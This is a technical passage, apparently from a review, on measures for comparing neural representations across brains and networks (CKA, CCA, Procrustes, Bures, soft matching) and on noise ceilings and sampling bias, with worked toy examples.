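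For the four pictures, four targets are enough to represent the average: category, size, the grouping of 1 and 4 against 2 and 3, and a constant. With G = I, R's readout of category is 4 times the target and A's equals the target, so their inner product is 4 · 1 · 4 = 16. For size the two readouts are reversed, and the product is again 16. Neither system has a linear readout of the other two targets, so those add nothing and the average is 32/4 = 8. The same calculation gives 17 for each system with itself, so the cosine is 8/17 = 0.47, the CKA found earlier.

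| Penalty on the readout | Measure | R and A | R and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large weights, G = I | cosine (CKA) | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Strong output, G = C | cosine (CCA-type) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Both, G = C + I | squared GULP distance (lower is closer) | 0.18 | 0.25 |

With the mixed penalty C + λI, the ranking reverses at a λ of about 1.2, with A closer to R below that value and B closer above it.

The readout behind CKA is a decoder whose weights make the output larger wherever the system's own signal is strong, whereas least-squares weights minimise the error in reproducing the target. This is why R's readout of category comes out four times too large. A high CKA therefore means that two systems amplify the same targets. Two systems can have a low CKA even if both decode every target perfectly, as R and A do for category and size.

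The assumption about targets matters as much as the penalty. If target values are uncorrelated across pictures, an arbitrary labelling gets the same weight as a meaningful one, whereas most real tasks give similar stimuli similar answers. Harvey and colleagues relax this assumption by defining K_z as the average of zzᵀ over the tasks of interest, so that the average agreement becomes the trace of K_X K_z K_Y. When size is the only task, the cosine between R's and A's readouts is 1, and B has no readout to compare. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the targets on which two systems agree most and least, which would show how far agreement on particular targets can differ from the average.

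Procrustes distance, the distance left between two response matrices after the best rotation, does not equal an average of this kind, but it limits one. Let P be the Procrustes distance after the penalty has rescaled both systems and each K has a trace of 1, and let d² be the average squared difference between their readouts. Harvey and colleagues prove that

P⁴/D ≤ d² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/D,

where D is the effective number of dimensions in which K_X and K_Y differ, and is at least 2. A small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts. The reverse holds only when D is small. With D = 50, two systems can have the largest possible Procrustes distance, √2, while d² is only 0.08, compared with a maximum of 2 when D = 2. Each system then spreads its signal so thinly that its readout of a random target is close to zero, and two readouts near zero are necessarily close to each other.

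These results cover linear regression on a fixed set of stimuli. Harvey and colleagues leave for later work both classifiers and how the estimates behave with limited samples of stimuli.

### Decodable information need not be used

A decoder shows what an experimenter can extract from a recording, but the rest of the brain may not extract the same information. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* distinguishes between the experimenter and the cortex as receivers of information. *Decoding the Brain* examines the common inference that if researchers can decode something from a pattern of activity, the pattern probably represents it. One argument for this "decoder's dictum" is that linear classifiers resemble the brain's own readout, since a single neuron could compute a weighted sum of its inputs.

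A powerful decoder weakens that case. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* notes that a strong enough decoder could classify images from the retina's activity, although image classification is not the retina's main purpose. Timing can also mislead, since activity in somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, might predict an upcoming movement only because motor cortex has sent it a copy of the command.

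If the category decoded from a brain area predicts a person's choices from trial to trial, the brain is more likely to be using that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Grootswagers and colleagues in which category could be decoded from much of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised.

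Researchers can test artificial networks more directly by *patching*, which means replacing part of a network's activity with activity from another input and checking whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) patched image networks trained to count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activity corresponding to the objects changed the answer, even though a decoder recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a decoder could read the count accurately from the corresponding activity, but patching it no longer affected the answer.

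The middle-layer result shows that decoders can also miss information that a system uses. The same can happen in a brain. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* explains that irrelevant features, such as an object's position, can abolish the average response to the relevant feature when they affect neurons nonlinearly. A linear decoder then cannot recover the relevant feature, although a nonlinear one might.

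Agreement between readouts is similarly limited. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, in which each layer only takes weighted sums, and shows that a change in one layer can be offset by a change in the next. Two networks can therefore compute different functions from hidden layers that predict each other well. For pairs of networks, Almudévar and Ortega recommend *stitching*, which means fitting a map from a layer of one network into a layer of the other, running the second network's remaining layers, and comparing the accuracy with that of the intact network. They do this in both directions and keep the lower score, because a layer can contain all the information required to replace another without the reverse being true. Only one direction is practical with a brain, because an analyst can map recorded activity into a network layer but has no comparable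 way to run the rest of a brain on a network's activations.

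## Canonical correlation analysis and Procrustes distance

Regression fits a map from one system to the other, and it may predict well in one direction but poorly in the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes analysis also fit maps, but only reversible ones, so the score is the same whichever system the analyst starts with. CCA allows any invertible linear map of either system, while Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections.

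### Canonical correlations

CCA finds the weighted sum of the recorded units, Xw, and the weighted sum of the model units, Yv, that correlate most strongly across stimuli. Their correlation is the first *canonical correlation*, ρ₁. The second comes from the most strongly correlated pair of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on, giving as many correlations as the smaller system has dimensions. All the correlations lie between 0 and 1.

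A single calculation finds all the pairs at once. Since the columns are centred, the correlation of Xw and Yv is

wᵀXᵀYv / √(wᵀXᵀXw · vᵀYᵀYv).

Substituting w = (XᵀX)^(−1/2)a and v = (YᵀY)^(−1/2)b turns this into aᵀHb / (‖a‖‖b‖), where

H = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2).

The maximum of this expression is the largest singular value of H, and the later pairs give the remaining singular values, so the canonical correlations are the singular values of H.

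H is the product of two *whitened* matrices, since X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) is X with all its principal components rescaled to the same size. This whitening uses the covariance of the responses across stimuli, whereas the whitening in RSA uses the covariance of the noise. If X = USVᵀ, the whitened matrix is UVᵀ, which does not depend on the singular values in S.

In the worked example, whitening divides R's category unit by 4 and its size unit by 2, so every response becomes ½ or −½. Whitening A gives the same table, so the canonical correlations of R and A are both 1. Model B has only one unit, which matches R's category unit perfectly, so R and B have a single canonical correlation of 1.

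### Turning the correlations into one score

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses the mean of the canonical correlations as its score. Others use the mean of their squares. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, statisticians have other summaries that nobody had applied to network similarity, such as Wilks's lambda, the product of the values 1 − ρᵢ². One perfect correlation makes that product zero, so it cannot distinguish B, which shares one dimension with R, from A, which shares two.

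Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean of the squared canonical correlations equals the R² from predicting the whitened recording from the model activations by unpenalized linear regression. Unlike encoding regression, CCA therefore counts every dimension of the recording equally, however little variance it has.

The mean also depends on which dimension count is used as the denominator. Raghu and colleagues divide by the number of dimensions in the smaller system, which gives B a score of 1 even though it contains no information about size. Dividing by R's two dimensions gives 0.5, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two dimension counts gives 0.71. A scores 1 under all three conventions. When two systems have different numbers of dimensions, a CCA score means little unless the researcher reports the denominator.

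### SVCCA and projection weighting

A network layer may have hundreds of dimensions that barely vary, and plain CCA gives each of them the same weight as the dimensions that vary most. Raghu and colleagues argue that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first keeps enough principal components of each system to explain 99% of its variance, then runs CCA on those components. In one of their tests, projecting a 512-unit layer onto its top 25 SVCCA directions preserved nearly all of the network's accuracy without retraining, while choosing 25 individual units did much worse.

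SVCCA keeps or drops each component entirely, so the choice of cutoff can change the score abruptly. At 99%, both components of R and A are kept and their score is 1. At 75%, only category is kept in R and only size in A, so the score drops to 0. SVCCA is also no longer invariant to every invertible linear map, because stretching a direction can move it above or below the cutoff.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cutoff with a weighted mean. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end and found that many canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that stabilised early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable soon became uncorrelated with their earlier versions. A plain mean gives both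 kinds equal weight and so underestimates how much two networks share.

Their *projection-weighted CCA* gives the i-th correlation the weight

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|,

where hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction's responses to the stimuli, scaled to length one, and xⱼ holds the responses of unit j. Directions that account for more of the original activity get more weight. In simulations with a fixed shared signal and a growing amount of unshared noise, the plain mean fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and the weighted mean hardly changed.

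For R and B, the weights from R are 4 for category and 2 for size. Counting size as a correlation of 0, the score is 4/6 = 0.67. Taking the weights from B instead gives 1, so the score is no longer symmetric. Rotating R also changes the score, because the weights depend on individual units. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations removes this dependence and gives the R² of linear regression, which is 0.80 for R and B.

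In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on convolutional networks, neither SVCCA nor projection-weighted CCA did much better than guessing, and SVCCA did poorly at every cutoff from 50% to 99%. On Transformers, however, projection-weighted CCA matched layers correctly 96.1% of the time when activations were taken from one particular point in each sublayer, compared with 86.0% for linear CKA. This is probably because the Transformer layers all had the same width, while the convolutional layers had very different numbers of units, and CCA scores rise with the number of units.

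### Why CCA needs many more stimuli than units

Each unit's responses to n stimuli form a vector with one entry per stimulus. The vectors of all the units in a system span a subspace, which contains every response pattern that a weighted sum of the units can produce. An invertible linear map of the units changes these vectors but not the subspace they span. Let the columns of U and U′ be perpendicular vectors of length one that span this subspace before and after the map, and let U_Y be the corresponding matrix for the other system. Then U′ = UB for some rotation or reflection B, so U′ᵀU_Y and UᵀU_Y have the same singular values. These singular values are the canonical correlations, which are the cosines of the angles between the two systems' subspaces, so the map leaves the canonical correlations unchanged.

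CCA cannot distinguish R from A because both span the plane that contains category and size. B spans a line in that plane.

The same picture shows how CCA fails when stimuli are scarce. Centred columns sum to zero, so they all lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Suppose X and Y each have n − 1 independent columns, as nearly any systems with at least n units will. The columns of U_X then span the whole space, as do those of U_Y. Let O = U_XᵀU_Y. Because U_XU_Xᵀ leaves every centred column unchanged,

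OᵀO = U_YᵀU_XU_XᵀU_Y = U_YᵀU_Y = I.

All the singular values of O are therefore 1, so every canonical correlation is 1 whatever the two systems are. With four pictures, a model whose three units output random numbers would score perfectly against any recording with three independent units.

The problem starts well before that point. Two subspaces of dimensions p and q in a space of n − 1 dimensions must share at least p + q − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. With 1,000 images and 600 linearly independent units in each system, at least 201 of the 600 canonical correlations equal 1. A later section covers how chance inflates scores in smaller samples.

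Kornblith and colleagues' more general result, that every score unchanged by invertible linear maps has this weakness, has a short proof. Let X and Y each have p columns and n independent rows. Adding p − n suitable rows to each gives square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and turns X′ into Y′, so it also turns X into Y. A score unchanged by A must therefore give X and Y the same value against any third system. Centred matrices have at most n − 1 independent rows, but the proof still works after leaving out one stimulus, because its row is minus the sum of the others.

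Projection weighting cannot fix this, because if every correlation is 1, their weighted mean is also 1. SVCCA helps only if the cutoff leaves far fewer components than there are stimuli. Another remedy is to fit the weights on some stimuli and measure the correlations on others, as in encoding regression.

### The best rotation

Procrustes analysis avoids the problem by allowing fewer maps. It looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y closest to X, which means minimising ‖X − YQ‖². Reflections have to be allowed because swapping two units is a reflection, and the order of units is arbitrary. For now, let the two systems have the same number of units. Multiplying out gives

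‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

because a rotation does not change the length of Y. The best Q is the one that makes the last trace as large as possible.

Peter Schönemann solved this problem in 1966. Write the singular value decomposition of XᵀY as LDNᵀ, where D holds the singular values d₁, d₂ and so on, and L and N are rotations or reflections. Moving L to the end of the trace gives

tr(LDNᵀQ) = tr(DZ) = Σ dᵢzᵢᵢ, with Z = NᵀQL.

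Z is also a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry is 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and Q = NLᵀ. The largest overlap is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, called the *nuclear norm* and written ‖XᵀY‖\*.

For R and A, RᵀA is diagonal with entries 8 and 8, so the best rotation is the identity and the overlap is 16. Swapping A's two units would match strong responses with strong ones, but it would match size with category, so the overlap would be 0.

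Researchers report the result in three ways:

- The *Procrustes similarity* is the cosine, ‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖‖Y‖).
- The *Procrustes distance* is what remains after the best rotation, √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*). Many researchers first scale both matrices to length one, which makes it √(2 − 2 · cosine).
- The *angle* is the arccosine of the similarity.

| Pair | Overlap | Cosine | 1 − cosine | Distance, both scaled to length one | Angle |
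|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and A | 16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 36.9° |
| R and B | 16 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 26.6° |
| A and B | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 63.4° |

B scores higher than A as a match for R, as it does under RSA and linear CKA, but by a smaller margin.

B has one unit and R has two, so no 2-by-2 rotation can act on B directly. Williams and colleagues suggest adding columns of zeros to the smaller system. These silent units don't change the distances between stimuli, so the padding is harmless. They also suggest reducing both systems to the same number of principal components, which can change the score if the discarded components matter. Neither step is necessary, because the nuclear norm formulas work for any numbers of units.

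Some papers use the name Procrustes for a different measure. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* finds the best rotation, then reports the average correlation between matching units. For R and A, that average is 1, because they differ only in the scale of each unit, which correlation ignores.

### Why the angle is a true distance

As with the three arrows earlier, one minus the cosine breaks the triangle inequality here. The distance from A to B is 0.55, but the distances through R sum to only 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.31. The angles do add up, with 36.9° + 26.6° = 63.4° up to rounding.

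Williams and colleagues prove that the angle always obeys the triangle inequality. For fixed matrices, with no rotation allowed, the proof is the familiar one for arrows of length one. Let X be at angle θ from Y, and Z at angle φ from Y. Split X and Z into a part along Y and a part perpendicular to Y. The parts along Y contribute cos θ cos φ to the inner product of X and Z. The perpendicular parts have lengths sin θ and sin φ, so they contribute at least −sin θ sin φ. The inner product is therefore at least

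cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ = cos(θ + φ),

and the angle between X and Z is at most θ + φ.

The triangle inequality for angles still holds when each angle is minimized over rotations. Let Q₁ be the best rotation of Y onto X, and Q₂ the best rotation of Z onto Y. The angle between X and ZQ₂Q₁ is at most the angle between X and YQ₁ plus the angle between YQ₁ and ZQ₂Q₁. Applying Q₁ to both Y and ZQ₂ leaves the angle between them unchanged, so this sum is the smallest angle between X and Y plus the smallest angle between Y and Z. The best rotation of Z onto X gives an angle no larger than Q₂Q₁ does, so the smallest angle between X and Z is at most the same sum.

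The proof requires that the allowed maps preserve distances, and that composing two of them or inverting one gives another allowed map. Regression maps don't meet the distance requirement because they can stretch and flatten. The same proof covers Procrustes distance.

### Clustering, mapping and averaging many systems

Besides making clusters reliable, a true distance lets analysts look up a system's nearest neighbours or draw a map with one point per system. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues drew such maps in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), before these corrections existed. They trained 2,880 recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) on each of three tasks, such as remembering three on–off signals. They then plotted the networks in two dimensions, using one minus the mean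 SVCCA correlation as the distance between each pair. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function, although all had learned the task. The architectures agreed much more when compared by how each network's activity settles into steady states.

Williams and colleagues later found that two dimensions are too few for an accurate map. They placed 48 mouse brain regions and 2,000 image networks as points in Euclidean space, so that the distances between points matched Procrustes angles as closely as possible. With about 20 dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the networks. Cortical regions separated from deeper ones, and the layers of the primary visual cortex were close together. The regions' positions also predicted their rank in an anatomical hierarchy. The networks' positions predicted their accuracy on new images,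 even when the researchers computed the positions from the first layer, which has the same design in every network.

Procrustes analysis can also average several systems. An analyst takes any one system as the initial average, rotates each system onto the current average, averages the rotated matrices, and repeats until the average converges.

Neuroscientists used Procrustes alignment before it was applied to comparing networks. In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues introduced *hyperalignment*, which uses Procrustes rotations to bring different people's fMRI responses into a common space. The participants watched the same feature film, and each moment of it served as a stimulus. People's voxels do not match one to one even after anatomical alignment, but after hyperalignment a classifier trained on some people's brain activity could recognise what another person was seeing about as well as one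 trained on that person's own data. Hyperalignment was meant to combine people's data rather than score how similar they were, but the computation is the same.

For layers of image networks, even a measure that allows only rotations may be too permissive. A convolutional layer applies a set of filters at every position in the image, and rotating all its activations together can mix positions. Williams and colleagues show with small images of digits that such a rotation makes a scrambled picture count as equivalent to an intact one. Their alternative mixes only the filters, using the same rotation at every position. This stricter score also stabilized with fewer images than the unrestricted version, which was still rising after 10,000.

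### One family from CCA to Procrustes

CCA is Procrustes analysis applied to whitened matrices. After whitening, the nuclear norm of H is the sum of the canonical correlations, and matrices with p and q independent units have lengths √p and √q. The Procrustes cosine is therefore the sum of the canonical correlations divided by √(pq), which is 1 for R and A and 0.71 for R and B.

Whitening can also be partial. Williams and colleagues introduce a setting α between 0 and 1, and replace X with

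X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)).

This turns each singular value s into αs + (1 − α). At α = 0 every component has size 1, as in CCA, and at α = 1 nothing changes, as in Procrustes. A supplement to the same paper instead uses the whitening matrix ((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(−1/2), which is closer to ridge regression. The two formulas agree at α = 0 and α = 1 but behave very differently in between.

| α | A, first formula | B, first formula | A, second formula | B, second formula |
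|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 1 (Procrustes) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The table gives each model's similarity to R. B overtakes A at α = 0.58 under the first formula, but not until α = 0.97 under the second. The same α can also have different effects in different data sets, because singular values grow with the number of stimuli and depend on the units of measurement. A study that uses partial whitening should report the formula and the scaling of the data along with α.

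Linear CKA squares the singular values of XᵀY before adding them, while Procrustes adds them unsquared. Squaring and adding the singular values of H gives the CCA-type cosine from the previous section. The four scores therefore differ only in whether they use XᵀY or H and whether they square the singular values.

| Treatment of the components | Singular values added | Singular values squared, then added |
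|---|---|---|
| Whitened | mean CCA: A 1.00, B 0.71 | CCA-type cosine: A 1.00, B 0.71 |
| Original sizes | Procrustes: A 0.80, B 0.89 | linear CKA: A 0.47, B 0.97 |

Kornblith and colleagues describe a related family of measures that penalise each system separately. With no penalties, the measure is the mean squared canonical correlation. As the penalty on the recording alone grows, it approaches the R² of regression, and as both penalties grow, it approaches linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues do not recommend these measures for exploratory work, because choosing the penalties by cross-validation is slow and the estimate depends on the sample size.

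### The same score from Gram matrices

Procrustes analysis appears to need a fitted rotation, unlike RSA and CKA, which compare tables of stimuli. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, show that Procrustes similarity can be computed either way. It equals the *normalized Bures similarity* of the two Gram matrices K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ,

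tr[(K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½] / √(tr K_X · tr K_Y).

Here K^½ is the matrix square root of K, which has the same eigenvectors as K and the square roots of its eigenvalues. Physicists call the numerator the *fidelity* and use it to measure how hard it is to tell two quantum states apart.

The proof starts from the fact that the singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀK_YX. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other preserves the nonzero eigenvalues, so K_YXXᵀ = K_YK_X and K_X^½K_YK_X^½ have the same ones as XᵀK_YX. The sum of their square roots is therefore both the nuclear norm of XᵀY and the fidelity. The denominators match because the trace of K_X is ‖X‖².

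For R, the Gram matrix has eigenvalue 16 along category and 4 along size, and for A the eigenvalues are reversed. The formula gives √(4 · 4 · 4) = 8 along category and √(2 · 16 · 2) = 8 along size. The sum is 16, and dividing by 20 gives 0.80 again.

This equality implies that the triangle inequality holds for systems with different numbers of units, because the size of a Gram matrix does not depend on that number. It also implies that the score approaches a definite value as researchers record more units, though a later section shows that convergence can be slow. The equality also means that the Procrustes distance between two systems is zero exactly when their RDMs of Euclidean distances are identical.

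CKA compares the same two Gram matrices, but its scores are only loosely related to Procrustes scores. Harvey and colleagues found two- to threefold differences between the two for randomly generated matrices. They also derive limits on how far the scores can diverge, and these limits widen as the number of dimensions grows. For two systems with ten dimensions each, a CKA of 0.5 is compatible with a Procrustes cosine anywhere from 0.22 to 1.

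CKA and the Bures distance also differ as training targets, for example when researchers train a network to be more like a brain. CKA measures straight-line distance between Gram matrices. Continuing along a straight line from one Gram matrix through another can lead to a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no set of responses could produce. Paths based on the Bures distance always stay within the set of possible Gram matrices. Harvey and colleagues leave the choice between the two measures open, to be made for each application.

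### Matching unit to unit

Procrustes analysis can still mix units together. A stricter test only reorders units to match them one to one. Any reordering is also a rotation or reflection, so the distance after the best reordering is never smaller than the Procrustes distance.

*Convergent Learning* (2015) compared two ways of pairing the units of two image networks. One matches each unit with its most strongly correlated partner, even if several units share that partner, and the other uses each partner only once. The two methods chose the same partner for many units. Where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse, because when a unit's most correlated partner was matched to another unit, the unit got an almost unrelated one instead.

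Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, show that letting units share partners has its own drawback. If two three-unit networks have nothing in common and a six-unit network contains copies of all their units, the first method matches both small networks perfectly to the large one, even though their score with each other is 0. A sufficiently wide layer would therefore look similar to any other layer.

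Their solution borrows from the theory of optimal transport. Each of the p units in the recording holds 1/p of some material, and each of the q model units must receive 1/q of it. Moving material from unit i to unit j costs the squared distance between their responses, ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖². If Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved, the *soft matching distance* is

√(min Σ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²),

where the minimum is over all plans that use up every supply and meet every demand. When the systems have equally many units, the cheapest plan never needs to split a unit's share, so the result is the best one-to-one pairing, apart from a constant factor. When the numbers differ, some units have to split. The distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. In the example with three networks, the corresponding correlation score is 0.5 between the large network and each small one.

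That correlation score is the average correlation between matched units, weighted by the plan. It is 1 for R and A, whose units match in pairs. It is 0.5 for R and B, because B's only unit is matched to both of R's units and its correlation with the second is 0. If A is rotated by 45 degrees, so that each of its units responds to both category and size, its Procrustes similarity to R stays at 0.80, but its soft matching score drops to 0.67.

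Khosla and Williams used this sensitivity to test whether the tuning of single units is arbitrary. In pairs of trained image networks, they gradually rotated the axes of one towards a random orientation and measured the soft matching score. The score was highest in the original axes and fell steadily with rotation. This held in early and late layers, and between networks with different architectures or training images. Separately trained networks therefore agree on their individual units more than expected by chance. This is probably because the activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes some axes special.

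The same authors then compared four image networks with human fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs. Linear regression ranked the networks similarly in all three high-level visual pathways they studied. Soft matching ranked convolutional networks above transformers, and placed all four networks closest to the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition. These results fit what neuroscientists expected, but they are weak evidence that the stricter score is better. Each voxel pools many neurons, so matching voxels with model units does not test the tuning of single neurons. Soft matching may also penalise differences that exist between healthy brains, since it did worse than ridge regression in Thobani and colleagues' comparisons between subjects.

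*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) applies the same idea to whole layers. It fits two transport plans together, rather than choosing one best layer for each brain region. The first plan divides each layer's weight among the layers or regions of the other system, and the second matches the units within them. This produces a single overall alignment even when the two systems have different numbers of layers.

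## Noise ceilings, sampling bias and chance scores

To interpret a similarity score, researchers need to know the score a perfect model would get on the same recording, called the *noise ceiling*, and the score an unrelated model would get, called the chance level. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.50 with a voxel's responses may be nearly perfect if the voxel is noisy, or mediocre if it is not. Depending on the number of stimuli and units, a CKA of 0.50 may reflect a real match or be what unrelated data would give.

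### The score of a perfect model

Call a voxel's true response to each stimulus its signal, and let σ_s² be the variance of the signal across stimuli. Each trial adds independent noise with variance σ_e², and averaging t trials reduces this to σ_e²/t. A perfect model predicts the signal exactly. Its covariance with the averaged recording is σ_s², because the noise is unrelated to the signal, so its correlation with the recording is

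σ_s² / √(σ_s² · (σ_s² + σ_e²/t)) = √(σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_e²/t)).

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the same ceiling for any noisy target, the square root of the signal's share of the total variance. Noise affects an imperfect model's covariance with the recording no more than it affects a perfect model's, so an imperfect model's correlation with the recording is its correlation with the signal multiplied by the ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling recovers the correlation with the signal.

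Suppose the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4. With 4 trials, the noise variance of the average is 1, so the ceiling is √(1/2) = 0.71. A model that correlates at 0.50 with this average reaches 71% of the ceiling. With a single trial, the same model would score 0.32, and with 16 trials it would score 0.63.

Nobody can observe the signal directly, so researchers estimate the ceiling from repeated trials. The most common way is to split the trials into halves, average each half and correlate the two averages across stimuli. In the example, averaging the 2 trials in each half leaves a noise variance of 2, so the correlation is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. The *Spearman–Brown correction*, 2r/(1 + r), converts this correlation into the reliability of the average of all 4 trials, which is 0.50. This reliability is the signal's share of the variance in that average, so the ceiling is its square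 root, 0.71.

Leaving out the square root is a common mistake. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, credit van Bree and colleagues (2025) with showing how it distorts model scores. Reliability is the correlation between two noisy measurements. A model's prediction contains no trial noise, so it can correlate with the recording more strongly than the two measurements correlate with each other. Using a reliability of 0.50 as the ceiling makes a model with a correlation of 0.50 look perfect, even though it explains 25% of the variance when 50% is explainable.

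Even with a correct noise ceiling, a model's score can also be overstated if a correlation is reported as a share of variance. *TRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts fMRI responses to films, reaches a normalised correlation of 0.54, which its paper describes as 54% of the explainable variance. The correlation has to be squared first, as it is in Brain-Score, which gives a figure closer to 30%.

Analysts can also estimate the ceiling without splitting the data. They measure how much responses to the same stimulus vary between trials, which gives the noise variance, and subtract the part that remains after averaging from the variance of the average response. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) used a formula of this kind on a story that people heard ten times. Some voxels had normalised correlations above 1 because the estimate is itself noisy. Noise can also make a split-half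 correlation negative. In that case, *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* sets the ceiling to zero, on the view that no model could predict such a voxel better than chance.

Models can also be noisy, because two copies of a network trained from different random starting points give somewhat different predictions. This limits how well any single copy can match the data. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which predicts people's ratings of how authentic images look, measures this noise by correlating the predictions of ten variants of each model. It then combines the result with the reliability of the ratings. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* makes a similar adjustment for RSA.

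### When the estimated ceiling is too low

Maier and colleagues worked out what the common noise-ceiling estimators converge to, then checked the results on simulated data with a known ceiling. If one person sees the same images repeatedly under the same conditions, the signal is the same on every trial. The variance method then gives the right ceiling on average, and so does the split-half method if the number of trials is even and all trials are equally noisy. Both can overestimate the ceiling for weak units when there are few stimuli, because estimates that fall below zero by chance are replaced with zero, while those that are too high by chance are kept.

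Both methods underestimate the ceiling if the signal changes between trials, because they treat the change as noise. Suppose the voxel in the example responds 1.5 times as strongly as usual on two of its four trials, and half as strongly on the other two. Its average response is the same as before, so the true ceiling is still 0.71, but the variance method gives 0.68. The error shrinks as the number of trials grows. It can be much larger when each "trial" is a different person, since responses differ more between people than they do within one person from day to day.

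Studies that use films or stories often record each person only once. Analysts then usually fit separate regression weights for each person and score the model on single recordings. Many estimate the ceiling by correlating each person's response with the average of everyone else's at the same location. This estimate stays too low however many people take part, because a location in one brain may mix several stimulus-driven signals in its own proportions. A model with fitted weights can reproduce a mix that the average of other brains doesn't. Some researchers include the person in the average, which inflates the estimate, and treat the result as an upper bound. In simulations where people differed, even this estimate fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight people.

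A third approach, introduced by Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021 and used in Brain-Score, fits a regression that predicts one person's responses from the recordings of the others. The analyst repeats this with larger groups and extrapolates to an infinite number of people. This can in principle reach the true ceiling even when people differ, but it needs very long recordings. In one of Maier and colleagues' data sets, 16 people watched an episode of *Sherlock*. Predicting one person's V1 from the other 15 people's V1 means fitting weights for 4,440 voxels with at most 1,976 time points, and the overfitting lowers the estimate. The extrapolation also assumes that the estimate levels off quickly as the group grows. Maier and colleagues suggest that these two problems may explain why encoding scores often exceed ceilings estimated this way.

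Their recommendations depend on how the recordings were made:

| Recordings | Model scored on averaged trials | Model scored on single trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same conditions | variance method, which has no systematic error with enough stimuli | correlation with the average of the other trials as a lower bound; correlation with the average of all trials as an upper bound |
| Different people or changing conditions | variance method, as a lower bound | highest of the correlation and regression estimates, chosen on separate data, as a lower bound |

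The upper bound for single trials also requires that no trial be much less noisy than the rest. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues advise reporting an interval from the raw score to the raw score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. With a raw score of 0.50 and a lower bound of 0.68, the interval is 0.50 to 0.74. An interval is less convenient for a leaderboard than a single number, but it prevents a model from appearing to explain everything when the ceiling estimate is too low.

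Noise that several trials share has the opposite effect. If the scanner drifts slowly during a run, repeats in that run drift together, and every estimator counts the drift as signal. Filtering out slow changes removes most of the drift.

### Upper and lower ceilings for RSA

RSA usually compares one model RDM with the RDMs of many people. The best possible model RDM would have the highest average correlation with theirs. Researchers can't observe that RDM, so they estimate its average correlation in two ways, which *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes. For the upper estimate, they correlate each person's RDM with the group average, including that person. This is too high because each person's noise is also in the average. For the lower estimate, they leave that person out of the average. This is too low because the average then comes from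 fewer people and is noisier than the true RDM.

If the distances in each person's RDM have a shared variance of 1 and an individual noise variance of 4, the true ceiling is √(1/5) = 0.45. The expected lower and upper estimates are 0.29 and 0.63 with 4 people, and 0.41 and 0.49 with 20. A model that scores between the two estimates may be as good as the data can show, but in a small study that range is wide enough to include quite poor models.

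A model that scores near a low ceiling isn't necessarily good, because the recording may be too noisy to reveal the model's faults. Maier and colleagues point out that RSA avoids the bias that differences between people cause in encoding models, because ordinary RSA makes one prediction for everyone.

### Few stimuli and many units push CKA up

Even without noise, some scores depend on the size of the response matrices. Linear CKA, for example, compares two Gram matrices. In random data, each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is a sum of squares and grows in proportion to the number of units. Off-diagonal entries are sums of positive and negative terms that partly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of that number. With enough units, a random Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the CKA of two unrelated random data sets approaches 1.

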